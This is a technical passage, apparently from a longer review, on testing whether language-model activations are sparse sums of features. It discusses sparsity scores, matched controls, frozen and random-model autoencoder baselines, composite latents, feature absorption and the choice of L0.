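This is early evidence from tiny models. Each percentage averages over several dictionary widths and penalty strengths, so a few bad settings can pull it down, and normalizing the reconstructions may be a poor design. Showing that results are sensitive to such choices is weaker than showing that infinitely many solutions are equally good, because most of the failing autoencoders were plainly worse. The grammars are known, but the sparsity of the transformers' activations is not, so a poor score could come from bad training or from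 the lack of a sparse code in the activations.

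## Comparing activations with data whose sparsity is known

The theorems in the previous section assume sparsity. To test this assumption, researchers can run the same sparse coding procedure on a model's activations and on artificial data whose sparsity is known, and see which artificial data the activations resemble. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) calls the average number of active features in such artificial data the "true L0", which is unknown for a language model.

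In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, compared a small transformer's activations with synthetic data. They generated 256-dimensional vectors, each a sum of about five out of 512 random directions, and a sparse autoencoder recovered the directions almost exactly when its L1 penalty was in the right range. They also found signs of good recovery that can be checked without knowing the true directions, such as agreement between the dictionaries learned by autoencoders of different widths. These signs looked quite different on the feed-forward activations of the six-layer transformer, where dictionaries of different widths often disagreed. The researchers listed several possible reasons, including undertrained autoencoders, background noise and features with no single consistent direction. One of them later strongly suspected undertraining, so the mismatch is weak evidence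 against sparse structure.

### Four ways to count active features

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to reduce the comparison to one number. They search for a dictionary D and non-negative codes z that minimise

‖x − Dz‖² + λ·sum(z)

averaged over the activations. There is no encoder. For each activation, the procedure picks the dictionary direction with the largest dot product, sets its coefficient to that dot product minus λ/2, subtracts the result and repeats until the next coefficient would not be positive. It then updates the dictionary and starts again. This avoids the weakness of a one-step encoder, although a greedy search can also miss the best code.

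A useful score should stay the same if every activation doubles in size, change smoothly when the activations change slightly, and come out near k when k features are fully active. Deng and colleagues considered four candidates:

- the L0 of the codes
- the final loss, which is the minimum the procedure reaches on the expression above
- the average coefficient norm, S = mean of sum(z) / mean of max(z)
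- the normalized loss, which is the final loss divided by λ · mean of max(z)

Dividing each term of the loss separately gives a normalized loss of S + MSE / (λ · mean of max(z)), where MSE is the mean squared error. The normalized loss is therefore a count of active features plus a penalty for reconstruction error.

Suppose a code has five active coefficients, 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the squared error is 0.03 and λ is 0.1. The coefficients sum to 4.0 and the largest is 1, so S is 4.0. The loss is 0.03 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 0.43, and dividing by 0.1 × 1 gives a normalized loss of 4.3. If all five coefficients were 1, the normalized loss would be 5.3. Both scores are near five because each coefficient counts as a fraction of the largest one. Adding twenty stray coefficients of 0.01 to the original code, with the same error, raises L0 from 5 to 25 but the normalized loss only from 4.3 to 4.5.

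The normalized loss is scale-invariant only if λ grows in proportion to the activations. If the activations become ten times larger and λ rises from 0.1 to 1, the normalized loss is still 4.3. If λ stays at 0.1, the normalized loss for the same code is 7.0. Deng and colleagues therefore set λ to about a tenth of the largest coefficient where they had enough computing power.

### Checking the scores on synthetic data

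To see which candidates work, Deng and colleagues drew 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions to serve as features. They set each feature's probability of being active so that *a* features were active on average, and drew the strength of each active feature uniformly between 0 and 1. They added a little Gaussian noise and ran the procedure on 16,384 vectors generated this way, with a dictionary of 2,048 directions. They treated *a*/2 as the correct score because the average strength is one half.

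The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss tracked the correct score up to about 20 and then levelled off. L0 overestimated the number of active features. The final loss depends on scale, so it does not measure the number of active features.

They also compared sparse data with three kinds of data that no sparse sum of directions describes well: a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, a heavy-tailed version in which some vectors are extremely long, and vectors whose coordinates are each randomly +1 or −1. The average coefficient norm and the normalized loss separated the sparse data from all three. L0 did not separate it from the heavy-tailed data, and the final loss did not separate it from the Gaussian.

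Changing the noise or making the dictionary four times too wide made little difference. In 64 dimensions, however, the scores did not clearly separate data with 20 active features from non-sparse data.

### Embeddings and BERT

Deng and colleagues first applied the normalized loss to token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before it processes any context. They tested four small versions of BERT, three models trained on simple children's stories (TinyStories), and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. In every model, the embeddings scored much lower than a Gaussian and within the range where the method had worked on synthetic data. Larger embeddings had higher scores, but the scores grew more slowly than the embedding size.

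The codes explained more than 90 percent of the variance, and some were easy to interpret. In GPT-2, the three largest components of "season" were directions for television and radio shows, times of the year, and lengths of time.

Deng and colleagues then ran the four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, and every layer scored as sparse. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Activations became less sparse in the middle layers and sparser again near the end. The researchers suggest that the middle layers detect many features and the last layers keep those needed for prediction.

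The comparison between layers is less certain than the overall result. Deng and colleagues used one value of λ per model when computing the codes because adapting it to each layer was not feasible. If activations grow from layer to layer, a fixed λ becomes a relatively weaker penalty and allows more small coefficients. Part of the pattern across layers could therefore reflect the size of the activations.

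### What the scores cannot distinguish

The plateau matters for current autoencoders. A score of 20 on the synthetic data corresponds to about 40 active features, because the strengths average one half. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the standard setting for GPT-2 is k = 64. If those 64 strengths were spread uniformly, the correct score would be 32, which is above the plateau. A layer with 64 active features and a layer with several hundred might then get similar scores. (Very uneven strengths would lower the score and could bring it back into the working range.)

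A plateau is expected, because a sum of many independent contributions approaches a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian, is one measure of the remaining difference. In the synthetic data of Deng and colleagues, it is about 5.4/a along a typical direction, where a is the number of active features, so it falls from 1.1 with five active features to 0.14 with forty. They also warn that the scores may get worse when the total number of features is much larger than the dimension. Doubling the total to eight times the dimension did not make the scores worse, and they were accurate up to about 32 active features, but a language model may have far more than eight times as many features as dimensions.

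A low score can also come from data that are not sparse. Suppose that activations have 768 dimensions but vary in only ten of them, with independent Gaussian values of equal variance. A dictionary with two opposite directions for each of the ten axes reconstructs them exactly. The ten absolute values sum to 8.0 on average and the largest averages 1.9, so the average coefficient norm is about 8.0/1.9, or 4.2. A reader could take this to mean that about four features are active at a time, but each activation uses ten, one for each axis.

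One very strong direction has a similar effect. If we add a sixth coefficient of 10 to the worked example, S falls from 4.0 to 1.4, even though the code is less sparse by L0. Such directions exist in some models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder on GPT-2 left 0.7 percent of the total variance unexplained but 14.9 percent of the "content" variance, meaning the variance outside the dominant direction. Together, these figures imply that about 95 percent of the variance lies in that direction. Deng and colleagues made sure that their BERT codes explained at least 98 percent of the variance, but that standard is easy to meet if BERT's activations have a similar direction.

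### Choosing a control

Deng and colleagues compared the embeddings with a Gaussian that has the same variance in every direction. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so they could score better than this Gaussian just because they have fewer effective dimensions. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations would be a stricter control, and it would reproduce both the ten-dimensional example and the dominant direction exactly.

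Shuffling gives an even stricter control. The principal components of a set of activations are perpendicular directions, ordered by variance, along which the values are uncorrelated. Shuffling each component's values across tokens, independently of the other components, keeps the covariance and the exact distribution along every component but destroys the other relations between them. However, if the model's features happen to lie along the principal components, the shuffled data are as sparse as the originals and the test misses real structure.

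| Control | What it shares with the activations | Explanation it rules out if the activations are sparser | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Dimension and overall scale | Any cloud of points in this many dimensions scores as low | Unequal variance across directions |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | Mean, variances and correlations | Few effective dimensions or a dominant direction | Heavy tails, clusters, curved features |
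| Shuffled principal components | Covariance and the distribution along each component | Heavy tails along individual components | Clusters, curved features |
| Noise fed into the trained model | The model's weights | The weights make any input look sparse | Sparsity that comes from the text and not from training |

None of these controls can establish that activations are sums of single directions, because data arranged in clusters or along curves would also differ from a matched Gaussian.

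Changing the control has already reversed one conclusion about autoencoders. Earlier work found that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changes a model's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the activation, which suggested that the autoencoder's errors were unusually harmful. But the random vectors were isotropic, meaning that they were equally likely to lie in any direction from the activation. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) used a better baseline and found that the effect of the errors was no longer abnormally high.

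### The nearest tests on larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the test by Deng and colleagues on a larger or newer language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained L1 autoencoders on the kind of toy data that Conjecture had used and on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. At the same explained variance, the codes for the toy data were much sparser than those for the Gaussian data. They then repeated the comparison with GloVe word vectors, which predate transformers, and found a smaller gap in sparsity between the word vectors and their Gaussian control. This suggests that word vectors are less cleanly sparse than the toy data, although the experiment used a single random seed and the control did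 not match the full covariance.

Heap and colleagues also passed both kinds of data through a small untrained network with one hidden layer. The outputs from Gaussian inputs were almost as sparse as those from sparse inputs. A nonlinear layer with random weights can therefore produce some of the apparent sparsity, which is a problem for any test that compares a model's later layers with a plain Gaussian.

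An experiment on trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters replaced the token embeddings with Gaussian noise, drawing a new vector each time a token occurred. TopK autoencoders with k = 32 often explained far less of the variance in the resulting activations than in activations from real text. So the trained weights alone don't make activations easy to describe sparsely. But autoencoders on randomly initialized models given real text scored close to those on trained models, which suggests that some of the structure comes from the text.

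In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) also started from known sparsity. They simulated pairs of networks that compress the same sparse features in different ways. The raw activations of each pair looked dissimilar, but autoencoders recovered much of the hidden similarity. In pretrained vision and language models, autoencoder latents also matched better across models than raw activations did. Superposition predicts this result, but the result gives no estimate of how many features are active.

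### Does GPT-2 treat sums of latents as real activations?

The tests so far measure how well sparse codes describe activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, instead built artificial activations from autoencoder latents and checked whether the model responds to them as it does to real ones.

The experiment relies on a pattern in how GPT-2 responds to changes. If you push an early activation gradually towards another point, the final layer at first changes little and then changes sharply. The sharp change comes sooner when the target is another real activation than when it is a random point. Giglemiani and colleagues took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, moved each in steps of length 0.5 towards a target, and recorded the step at which the final layer changed fastest. They used 1,000 perturbations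 for each kind of target:

- real activations from other text
- random points from a Gaussian with the mean and covariance of real activations
- random latents, with the strengths of the latents active on the starting activation
- frequency-matched latents, where each active latent gives way to one that is active about equally often
- geometry-matched latents, which also preserve each latent's cosine similarity to the strongest latent

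They compared the distributions of steps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because nearer targets cause earlier changes, they also ran a version in which every path took 100 steps to reach its target.

| Target | Mean step, fixed step length | Distance from real activations, fixed step length | Distance from real activations, 100 steps to target |
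|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 41.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched Gaussian | 52.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Random latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.9 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Geometry-matched latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

With a fixed step length, only the geometry-matched activations came close to real ones. Distances were similar in another batch of runs, at 0.45 for the Gaussian, 0.28 for frequency matching and 0.11 for geometry matching. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that real activations are not a "bag of SAE latents", meaning an arbitrary combination of latents, and that the relations between latents matter.

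The last column weakens this conclusion. Once the distance to the target no longer matters, random latents come closer to real activations than geometry-matched ones do. Much of geometry matching's advantage may therefore come from placing the target nearer the starting point. Still, in both versions, every kind of latent sum resembles real activations more than the covariance-matched Gaussian does, which is evidence that the dictionary contains information about the model beyond the covariance of its activations.

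*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* points out another weakness of the design. A path from one activation to another also subtracts the original activation, so the result does not reflect the target alone. This affects all five kinds of target, though not necessarily equally.

Real activations also sit on plateaus, regions where small changes barely affect the output. Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether artificial activations do too by moving from each kind towards random points. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. Geometry-matched activations had plateaus no flatter than those of random Gaussian points, and frequency-matched activations had less flat ones. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained very little of the difference between real and artificial activations.

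Real activations could still be sparse sums despite this failure, because a sparse code can have strict rules about which features occur together. The artificial activations ignored co-occurrence and did not closely match the cosine similarities among real active latents. The failure does show that knowing the dictionary and the typical number of active latents is not enough to generate activations that GPT-2 processes like real ones. The experiment covered one layer of one small model and prompts of ten tokens, so larger models may behave differently.

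## Whether good autoencoder scores are evidence for sparse structure

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by how much variance it explains and whether people can interpret its latents. If both scores are high, they often conclude that the autoencoder has found the model's features. The scores support that conclusion only if they would be lower for activations without a sparse code, or for an autoencoder that had learned nothing.

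### How much random directions explain

Explained variance, which is one minus FVU, does not start from zero. Take any vector x of length one in 2,304 dimensions, the size of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Draw 73,728 unit-length directions at random and keep the 160 with the largest dot products with x. A dot product between x and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. The largest 160 all lie more than 2.85 standard deviations above zero, and their squares average about ten times the variance. The squares therefore add up to

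S ≈ 160 × 10 / 2304 ≈ 0.69

If each direction's coefficient is c times its dot product with x, the sum has length cS along x. The parts at right angles to x are nearly unrelated to one another, so their sum has a squared length of about c²S. The squared error is therefore about (1 − cS)² + c²S, which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + S), where it equals 1/(1 + S). The directions then explain S/(1 + S) of the vector's squared length, or about 41 percent.

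This calculation uses no information about x, so it holds whatever structure the activations have, if any. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in effect tested the calculation in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed an autoencoder's decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. With 160 active latents out of 73,728, this autoencoder explained 43 percent of the variance at one layer of Gemma and 40 percent at another. For Llama 3 8B, with 4,096-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the calculation gives 30 percent and the experiment gave 27 percent.

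An ordinary autoencoder explains 81 to 89 percent at the same layers, so it finds structure that random directions miss. Some of this structure is just unequal variance. When the researchers drew the random directions from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, the frozen decoder's score at the first Gemma layer rose from 43 to 57 percent.

### Frozen autoencoders beside trained ones

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines, each of which prevents part of the autoencoder from learning:

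- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder directions, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder. Chance largely decides which texts activate each latent.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

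They compared the baselines with fully trained autoencoders on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, using 500 million tokens of web text. Besides explained variance, they measured performance on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing trains a simple classifier on the one or five latents that best separate examples of a concept, such as a profession or a language, from other examples. A classifier that guesses at random would score 0.5. Causal editing uses the RAVEL benchmark, which tests whether changing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, an edit might copy latent values from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

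The table gives results for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest entries across a batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. L0 is 160, and each score is averaged over three seeds. A dagger marks scores significantly below the trained autoencoder's at the 5 percent level. The researchers did not report significance for five-latent probing.

| Layer | Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
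|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570† | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554† |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785† | 0.659† | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475† | 0.638† | 0.731 | 0.641† |
| Gemma 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.512 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555† | 0.730† | 0.818 | 0.493† |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812† | 0.758 | 0.823 | 0.509 |
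| | Frozen encoder | 0.562† | 0.722† | 0.812 | 0.492† |
| Llama 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426† | 0.689† | 0.771 | 0.491† |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699† | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424† | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492† |

(The frozen decoder here uses directions drawn from the activations' covariance.)

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders on the standard metrics, citing baseline scores of 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, against 0.72 on both for the trained ones. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. At layer 12 of Gemma, no baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every score. The frozen decoder nearly matches it on probing but does much worse on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but does much worse on probing.

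Across both architectures tested (BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and both ways of drawing random directions, there are 30 comparisons per score. The trained autoencoder is significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for one-latent probing and 20 for editing. For five-latent probing, it has the higher average in all 30. With only three seeds, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

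The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every feature is almost at right angles to a given random direction, so a soft-frozen latent can move substantially towards whichever feature helps most. It can learn a useful part of that feature even though, as Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate, a random direction has essentially no chance of starting with a cosine of at least 0.8 to a given feature. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which still permits a cosine of 0.31 to a feature at right angles, explained variance at layer 12 fell from 0.785 to 0.691, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

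They introduced this baseline because the decoder directions of ordinary autoencoders seem to move little early in training. After 5 percent of training, one JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80 percent of the variance, compared with 86 percent at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. This suggests that much of the early improvement in reconstruction comes from small adjustments, but it is weaker evidence about the directions the autoencoder ends up with.

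The editing results provide little evidence about two of the three layers, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, where every autoencoder scores between 0.48 and 0.54. The score averages the rate at which the intended fact changes and the rate at which other facts stay the same, so an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama collapsed, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing at chance, and it still scored 0.485 for editing.

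The baselines come closest to the trained autoencoders on interpretability. A language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description. The interpretability score is the accuracy with which a second model uses that description to predict which of 100 other texts activate the latent. Soft-frozen BatchTopK latents averaged 0.88 and trained ones 0.90, in a single run with 200 latents each. About 30 percent of latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7, even though training had almost no influence on which texts activated them.

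Activations for similar texts tend to lie near each other, so the texts that score highest along any direction are likely to have something in common. A direction could therefore look interpretable even if the model used a dense code.

### High explained variance with the features missing

To test whether autoencoders recover features when the sparse assumption is true, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions. Each vector had 20 active features on average, with strengths that varied moderately around one. In one version, every feature was equally likely to be active. In the other, the probabilities ranged from about 6 in 100 to 3 in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language. The autoencoders had the correct width (3,200) and L0 (20).

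When every feature was equally likely to be active, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders (the last train nested dictionaries of several sizes) all explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. This is possible because even a random dictionary can explain much of the variance. With 20 of 3,200 latents active in 100 dimensions, the calculation for random directions gives about 62 percent, only a little less than these autoencoders achieved.

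TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to TopK's stricter constraint, which gives training less room to find alternative representations. The data therefore contained enough information to identify the dictionary, and the other architectures failed because of their objectives or their training.

When features had unequal probabilities of being active, all four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so the failure is less severe for a typical vector than these percentages suggest. If the recovered features are the most frequent 8 percent, they account for about 55 percent of all feature activity, or about 11 of the 20 features active at a time. The most frequent 43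 percent account for almost 99 percent. However, the percentage of features recovered is the relevant figure for someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature.

The test is also harder in one respect than the setting researchers assume for real models. The compressed-sensing estimate of the dimensions needed, k·log(m/k), is about 100 for the test, which equals the number of dimensions available even before the constant factor. For 160 active latents out of 73,728 on Gemma, the estimate is about 980, well below the 2,304 available. The test is easier in other respects, because its features are independent, unlike real ones.

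The ranking was the same when features were correlated. On SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with structured correlations, TopK with k = 20 explained 90 percent of the variance and had an average best cosine similarity of 0.64 between true features and latents. BatchTopK with k = 100 explained 89 percent, but its average similarity was 0.49. Two dictionaries can therefore explain almost the same variance but differ considerably in how well they recover the true features.

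TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored competitively with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's better recovery on synthetic data is an artefact of the synthetic setup. That inference is too strong, because probing and editing scores do not measure recovery. TopK could have found more of Gemma's features without scoring much higher.

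### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and left the autoencoder intact. Their TopK autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as activation dimensions. They used trained Pythia models and three random versions of each: the original weights from before training, weights redrawn from Gaussians with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and redrawn weights combined with the trained token embeddings. They also included the noise control from the previous section.

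They scored interpretability by "fuzzing". A language model writes a description of a latent from examples, then judges whether the tokens marked in other texts are ones that activate it. For the largest Pythia model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest model tested, with 70 million parameters, scored lower than the trained one. Earlier work on one-layer transformers also found different interpretability scores for trained and random models.

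One explanation from Heap and colleagues is that a random network passes on sparse structure already present in the text. Suppose an input is x = Dz plus noise, where z is sparse. A layer that multiplies it by a random matrix W outputs (WD)z plus transformed noise. The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse code z stays the same. This argument covers only linear layers, but in a small example with a nonlinear network, the sparse structure also seemed to survive and may even have become clearer. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

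Activations could inherit sparse structure from the text itself, because each position holds exactly one token out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. An autoencoder on Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, enough for several per token. To test whether latents simply respond to individual tokens, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens, and this did not change with depth.

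Interpretable latents do not show that a model has learned anything, because a random transformer produces them too. This result is weaker evidence against sparse structure, because a random transformer's activations may also have a sparse code. If they preserve the sparsity of text, an autoencoder that finds sparse structure in them is correct. The noise control, which removes the consistent link between a token and its embedding, is closer to a test of sparsity, and scores fell there.

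Heap and colleagues also note that autoencoders did considerably better on trained chess-playing transformers than on random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way words are.

### Composite latents

Even when activations really are sparse sums of directions, the sparsity objective can produce the wrong latents. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till (2024) gives an example with three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder may achieve a lower loss by using its third latent for the combination of features 1 and 2 and leaving out feature 3 than by learning one latent per feature.

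Suppose the features in the example are at right angles and have strength 1 when active. Feature 1 occurs alone on 10 percent of tokens, feature 2 alone on another 10 percent, both together on 10 percent, and feature 3 alone on 1 percent. The loss is the squared error plus λ = 0.2 times the sum of the code's entries. The table gives the loss on each kind of token under the best code, which lowers each active latent by 0.1 at this λ.

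| Active features | Share of tokens | Loss with latents for 1, 2 and 3 | Loss with latents for 1, 2 and "1 and 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 only | 10% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 3 only | 1% | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Average over all tokens | | 0.078 | 0.075 |

The composite dictionary has the lower average loss. Its loss is 0.107 lower on each token with both common features and 0.81 higher on each token with feature 3, so it does better overall whenever the pair is more than about 7.6 times as common as feature 3. It also explains 96 percent of the variance, so its score gives little indication that it is missing one of the three features.

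A lower λ reduces the incentive to combine features but also makes the codes less sparse. A fourth latent would recover feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occurred in the same proportion. If their proportions vary, the autoencoder may instead use the extra latent for another mixture of the two. Till suggests that this is why wider dictionaries seem to split features. In a dictionary of 512 latents, researchers at Anthropic had found one for "the" in mathematical prose. In a dictionary of 16,384, they found one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They took this as a sign that the model has many fine-grained features. On Till's account, the model might have one feature for "the" and others for the topics, which the autoencoder combines.

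Till proposed penalizing decoder directions that are not at right angles to each other. In an informal trial posted under the article, an autoencoder for a one-layer model scored 0.828 for reconstruction with such a penalty and 0.846 without it, at about the same L0. The small drop is compatible with nearly orthogonal features, but one trial on such a small model is weak evidence.

### Absorption

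Composite latents are particularly likely when one feature implies another. The token "short" starts with S, so a latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction, and the separate "starts with S" latent can stay off on that token. The reconstruction is just as good, and one fewer latent is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

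The researchers first produced feature absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25 percent of inputs and each of the others on 5 percent. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then allowed feature 1 to occur only when feature 0 did. Latent 0 still had the correct direction, but it stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0. Latent 1 pointed along the sum of features 0 and 1. This lowered the average number of active latents from 0.40 to 0.35 with no loss in reconstruction.

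In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent appeared to detect tokens that start with S but did not activate on "short", while a latent for the word "short" did. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Turning it off strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from this latent, turning it off had no significant effect.

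Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly but on which all the main latents for that letter are off. They counted an absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and its direction pointed partly along the probe's. The absorption rate is this count divided by the number of tokens the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active.

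Absorption is not evidence against the assumption that activations are sparse sums, because it occurred in toy data that satisfied the assumption exactly. It does show that an inactive latent is poor evidence that its feature is absent. Someone monitoring a latent for deception, for example, could miss the cases that have a more specific latent.

### The wrong number of active latents

Absorption becomes rarer as L0 rises, but a higher L0 can cause other problems. *Sparse but Wrong*, by David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, shows that an L0 below the true number of active features makes autoencoders mix correlated features. For example, suppose that feature 1 is always active with strength 1, feature 2 is active with strength 1 half the time, and only one latent may be active. A latent along feature 1 leaves an average squared error of 0.5. A latent along (1, 0.5) mixes the two features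 and matches neither, but it reconstructs better, with a squared error of 0.2 on every token.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when an autoencoder's L0 is below the true L0, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so training moves away from it. In a toy model with 50 features, 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, they trained an autoencoder with an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. The correct dictionary would therefore look worse than a wrong one on a plot of error against sparsity, which is the usual way to compare autoencoders.

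Features that seldom occur together also mix, with a negative sign, so a latent for French poetry might include a small negative Harry Potter component. When L0 was too low, the mixing affected every latent, whereas at an L0 of 18, which was too high for the same toy model, the autoencoder mixed features but still learned many of them correctly. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 during training recovered the features, while one that started at 2 and moved up did not fully recover them. A high L0 did more harm in a different synthetic study, cited by Lamsiyah and colleagues, with 128 true features. The share of features that TopK recovered fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when k rose from 20 to 50.

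Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their decoder directions overlap more. In the toy model, the average overlap was lowest at the true L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose steeply when L0 dropped below about 200, and performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks peaked near 200. Many published autoencoders, even for large models, have an L0 below 100, which is too sparse by this measure.

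The figure of 200 is uncertain. For Gemma, the overlap has a long, shallow minimum, so it is better evidence against a low L0 than for any particular best value. Chanin and colleagues had earlier found that latents for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in Gemma's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in its later ones. They warned against inferring an optimal L0 from this because the result varied from letter to letter. The true L0 may also differ between features. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents looked cleaner than at 200, while others looked more mixed.

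If Gemma's activations are sparse sums, as the toy data are by construction, the steep rise at 200 measures how sparse they are. To use the rise as evidence that they are sparse, someone would first have to show that dense data do not produce a similar one.

### Which scores bear on the assumption

Explained variance is evidence about sparse structure only when compared with a control that has the same dimension, width and L0. The large gap between trained autoencoders and frozen decoders shows that activations have structure that random directions don't capture. But a dense code confined to relatively few dimensions would also produce a gap, so the gap doesn't show that the structure is a sparse sum. The frozen baselines change the autoencoder and the random transformers change the model, so neither can replace the covariance-matched control described in the previous section.

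Interpretability and sparse probing scores are even weaker evidence of sparsity, because they measure whether individual latents track recognisable properties, and latents with random components do this fairly well. The scores also don't establish that the latents are separate variables for the model. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders on sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over about ten latents. Changing the strength of the best latent for one concept often affected several other concepts.

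Poor latents are equally weak evidence against the assumption. Composite latents, absorption and mixing from a low L0 all occur in perfectly sparse data, and training itself can cause runs to disagree. Recovery of known features tests the method directly, but is possible only on synthetic data. The most informative scores for real activations therefore measure how much lower the error is than on a matched dense control, and how close it is to the error on synthetic sparse data at the same settings.

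## How reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows

The error of a single autoencoder is hard to interpret, so researchers test the sparse assumption by training autoencoders of increasing width on the same activations and fitting a curve to the errors. They hold L0, the average number of active latents, fixed because activating more latents would also lower the error. If the activations are sparse sums of features, the error should fall to a low noise level as the dictionary grows, though a dense part should make it level off at a higher value.

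### The law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues ran this experiment with TopK autoencoders on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and from a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and smaller models of the same design. They scaled every activation to length one and measured the error as FVU. For the width experiment, they trained each autoencoder to convergence, when more data no longer noticeably lowers the error. The GPT-4 plot covers k from 32 to 512 and widths below a million latents.

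The errors followed the law

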